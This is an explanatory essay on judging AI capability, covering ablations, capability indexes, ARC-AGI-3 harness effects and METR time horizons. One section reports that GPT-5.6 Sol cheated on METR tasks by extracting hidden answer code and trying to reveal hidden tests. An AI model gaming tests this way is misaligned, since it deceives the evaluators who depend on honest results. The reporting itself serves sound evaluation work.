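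Davidson and colleagues reproduce results for a 1-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's competitive programming system, as its developers added six techniques in turn. The solve rate started at 6.7% and moved to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. The fourth technique seems to have helped most, but its effect may have depended on the three before it. The last seems useless, though it might have helped if added earlier. Testing every combination would take 64 conditions instead of seven. A check that needs fewer conditions is to remove one technique at a time from the finished system. Comparing the resulting drop in solve rate with the gain from adding that technique alone shows whether its value depends on the others.

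When inference budgets are unequal, a technique gets credit for gains that come from extra computation. The verifier that matched the gain from at least 26 times more training compute also needed about 200 times as much computation per answer. A fair baseline would give the model without a verifier the same inference budget, for example by sampling many answers and taking a majority vote. However, using more tokens doesn't guarantee a better score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with a harness that used 257 million input tokens and 57.8% with one that used 3.9 million.

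Testing a technique on a model already trained to use it can also understate the technique's contribution. An instruction to think step by step greatly improved some older models, but may add nothing to a model trained to write a chain of thought. The reasoning itself can still matter, since preventing the model from writing it could cause a large drop in performance. When developers train a model inside their own harness, comparing it with another harness can overstate the contribution of their harness's design. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness's transcripts lost up to 29 points in another, but such a drop is partly due to the model's unfamiliarity with the new harness.

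Developers also choose which ablations (tests that remove or replace one component) to publish. Suppose a developer compares ten useless changes with one baseline, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the best change will appear to add 2.3 points. If the developer reports only that change, readers will see a plausible but false gain. Rerunning both the change and the baseline on new questions would usually expose the mistake. Listing all the changes tried would also help.

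Finally, a comparison may measure how well someone set up the test. Liu and Han cite one harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In their own early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the bug. They discarded those runs and cut off the agents' web access.

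## Judging whether the whole is generally capable

Evaluators have four main ways to judge whether a finished system is generally capable. They can combine many benchmarks into one score, profile the system's abilities separately, set tasks unlike anything in training, or measure how long a task the system can complete. A system can look general on one of these tests and narrow on another.

### One score from many benchmarks

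The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model. Few models have taken every benchmark, so Epoch AI works out how hard the benchmarks are by comparing models that have taken several of them. A model gets a higher index by doing well on the harder ones. Its expected score on any one benchmark then follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a (C − D)))

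Here C is the model's index, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise. On an invented benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.2, a model with an index of 130 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 88%, and one at 160 should score 98%. The benchmark hardly distinguishes between models above 160, so comparing them requires harder benchmarks.

A single index is useful only if scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and they do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories, where 1 means that both benchmarks rank the models identically. But some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period look more closely correlated.

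Psychologists found a similar pattern in people's test results and named the common factor g. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies their method to 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Krakauer points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A high index therefore doesn't show that a model can do everything a person can.

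It also doesn't show why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* offers two explanations. There may be a real general capability that improves performance everywhere, or developers may work on every domain separately before each release. Suppose a developer buys training data for law and chemistry, and each new model gains 10 points in both. The scores would be perfectly correlated even if the law data didn't improve chemistry performance. Testing the models in a domain that no developer prepared for would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

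Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that, after removing the common factor, the main remaining pattern distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which do relatively well on agent tasks and less well on vision and mathematics. People differ from models much more than models differ from each other. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in the early ARC-AGI tests but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can reproduce how people and models rank on both tests.

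### Profiles of separate abilities

A profile of separate scores shows where a system is strong and where it is weak. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from research on human intelligence, including knowledge, reasoning, vision and long-term memory, and weights them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 just under 60%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

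The total depends heavily on how the scores are combined. If evaluators average the ten scores with equal weight, a system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory scores 90%. That sounds close to human, even though the system could never learn a new job. If evaluators instead multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, the same system scores zero. Neither method is obviously right, so the ten separate scores are more informative than the total.

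The *ADELE technical blog* argues that factors extracted from benchmark scores do little to explain or predict how a model will perform on new tests or in real use. Its team defines a moderate number of basic capabilities in advance and rates how much of each a task requires. If a task needs more reasoning than a model has shown elsewhere, the model would be expected to fail it, however much it knows. Evaluators can check such predictions on tasks the model hasn't attempted.

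### GPT-6 Astra in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The score therefore depends on both whether a system finishes and how many actions it uses. For comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles.

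ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
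|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did much better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

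There is a reasonable case for each score. The human players remembered everything they had worked out on earlier turns, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions they played under. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning also gives it no hints about the games. In the Standard harness, the model must also choose what to write down before it loses the rest. But this requirement is the same for every model, so the Standard score is better for comparing developers. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

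Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Sol would also have scored higher with OpenAI's features. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described Sol completing all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

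With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, but it was far less cost-efficient. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the best Astra run cost as much as roughly 1,470 human attempts.

These results are good evidence that Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar work in general. ARC Prize describes the games as narrow in scope and format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

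### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon measures generality differently, by asking how much work a model can complete without help. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks and gave models the same tasks. It then fitted a curve to each model's results. In simplified form,

odds of success = (h/t)^b

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even. With a horizon of 4 hours and b = 1, a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Someone who needs 80% reliability should therefore think of it as a one-hour model.

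In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all. A later analysis partly supports him. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so human time is still a useful guide.

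The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. Yet the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend seems more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR's human testers were systematically more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

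### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Those errors are small compared with the effect of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating differently. In METR's (2026) tests, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submission contained code to reveal the hidden tests.

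| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds without cheating in two, fails without cheating in three, and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Long tasks have a large effect on where the fitted curve crosses 50%, so the way the evaluator treats cheating can change the horizon substantially.

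METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the model will do a job as instructed, but it can underestimate capability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model for finding flaws in a test that a customer's real task may not have. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

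METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. Fixing the bugs and rerunning the affected tasks would make the test better. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats.

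### Judgement and real research work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

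Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. thezvi describes a similar contrast in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

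In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's usual tasks are too unlike real work to support claims about AI replacing workers. A program scores them all, which limits how open-ended they can be. None involves coordinating with anyone else, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. METR lists these limitations itself.

OpenAI has since published figures from its own research work, which avoids some of those problems. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's working week is the usual 50% horizon, it is about 10 to 20 times as long as the tasks on which OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time.

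In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds an even wider gap at an 80% success rate. He estimates that agents reach that rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that the horizons inferred from capability indexes are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Part of the gap comes from how people estimate the time. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam notes that a specialist in the area might be up to ten times faster. The 80% comparison is also less certain, because he adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or impossible tasks and did not use directly measured horizons for the newest models. Even so, the research figures are the better guide to what agents now accomplish inside these companies. METR's horizons are more useful for comparing models over time, because the models attempt the same tasks.

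### Why capability might stay bounded

If progress depends on answers a program can check, models should keep improving in areas such as mathematics and code but fall behind in work whose quality is hard to judge. METR's judgement tasks fit this argument well. Critics usually reply that reward models already extend training well beyond checkable tasks.

OpenAI's breakdown partly supports the reply. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The simplest form of the argument predicts the opposite order, because a program can check software more easily than the quality of a written summary. The communication tasks may have been shorter or easier, though, and the same article describes research judgement as a continuing weakness.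 It is still unclear whether people can supply good enough rewards for such judgement. It can take months to find out whether a research direction was good, and preferences collected sooner may reward proposals that merely sound promising.

Another argument is that models don't learn from practice after release as a new employee does. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so an agent that spends a day learning how a company's accounts work has to relearn them the next day unless the harness saved something useful. Supporters of current methods reply that the context and external files can hold what the model learns, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are the best evidence for this. With fixed parameters and only its own notes, Astra scored 62.7% on games it had to learn while playing. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans in a compact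 notation of its own.

But a game is short, and notes are better for recording rules than for teaching skills. People can read a page about editing a novel and still need years of practice to do it well. A direct test would give an agent several hundred related jobs from one workplace, let it keep any notes, and compare its performance on the last fifty jobs with its performance on the first fifty. If it stopped improving early while human recruits kept improving, fixed parameters would be a plausible cause.

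The third argument for a limit is that systems succeed at what they have been prepared for, so one that seems general may only be broad. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning with a search tool did not improve performance in mathematics. The separate-work explanation of benchmark correlations is the same argument on a larger scale. Astra's results are again the strongest counterevidence, because it did well on games that ARC Prize had not published. But those games were of the same kind as the public ones, which anyone can play, so developers knew the format and could prepare for it. Success on new games in a known format shows less generality than handling a new occupation would, but it takes more than recalling stored answers.

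### Why gains might compound

The common factor behind benchmark scores can't settle whether gains compound. People who expect them to can argue that the factor reflects a real general capability, in which case anything that raises it should help almost everywhere, including in areas with no good rewards. But the scores would correlate in much the same way if developers had improved every area separately.

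Transfer experiments are more direct, because the researchers know what they trained. In the earlier studies, chat training improved mathematics, training on images improved spatial reasoning in words, and training on algorithmic puzzles improved algebra. Critics can argue that part of these gains came from better formatting or from bringing out what the model already knew, which is the issue in the pass@k dispute. Tools can broaden capability without transfer, since a fixed model with an interpreter can carry out computations too long to write out. None of these results shows gains that keep growing from one round of training to the next.

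The most important evidence of general capability is whether AI speeds up its own development. A better model that does more of the research could help produce the next model sooner, and that model could do still more. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, a figure based on its own models' ratings of the work. A month earlier, the company had said it didn't believe its models had produced a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

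The two statements are compatible. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and people spent all their time on the rest, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Help with the remaining tasks would increase that speedup, while time spent supervising Claude would reduce it.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The main result of its November report, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

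METR's best guess was that progress on easily measured tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) If the contributions simply add, AI accounted for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier.

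This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own figure, because an outside organisation examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. However, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up. Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

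Equal steps on a capability index represent equal gains only under the assumptions of its statistical model, so a line that gets twice as steep doesn't prove that useful capability is growing twice as fast. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because a developer whose models improve mostly on checkable tasks would score higher on an index made of checkable benchmarks.

Staff reported even larger gains. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. People often misjudge such effects, but the figure could be accurate without progress becoming 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share s of the research process by a factor of 12, the overall speed-up is

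1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

This equals 2 when s is about 55%. With the other 45% unchanged, even infinitely fast help could raise the total to only 2.2. For gains to compound, AI must therefore also speed up the remaining work, which may include waiting for experiments and deciding what to try. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

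### What the leading figures conclude

OpenAI has made the boldest claim about a finished system. At Astra's launch, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people may look back on AGI as having arrived at "about this time" and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's November report is more cautious about research, describing the benefit from agents as uneven and people as central to the work. The company still aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

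Anthropic's public position is mainly about speed. It plans to strengthen security and monitoring before its own rate of progress doubles, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November report as showing that Anthropic had already passed that threshold.

François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, has long argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and ARC Prize's definition of AGI follows that idea. By the foundation's measure, Astra was more efficient than the human players. Chollet was one of the reviewers of the analysis that described Astra as a step change but did not call it AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the whole approach. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him calling large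 language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a much more demanding standard than the one in Brockman's remark, under which AGI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before Astra's release and METR's report on Anthropic. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.
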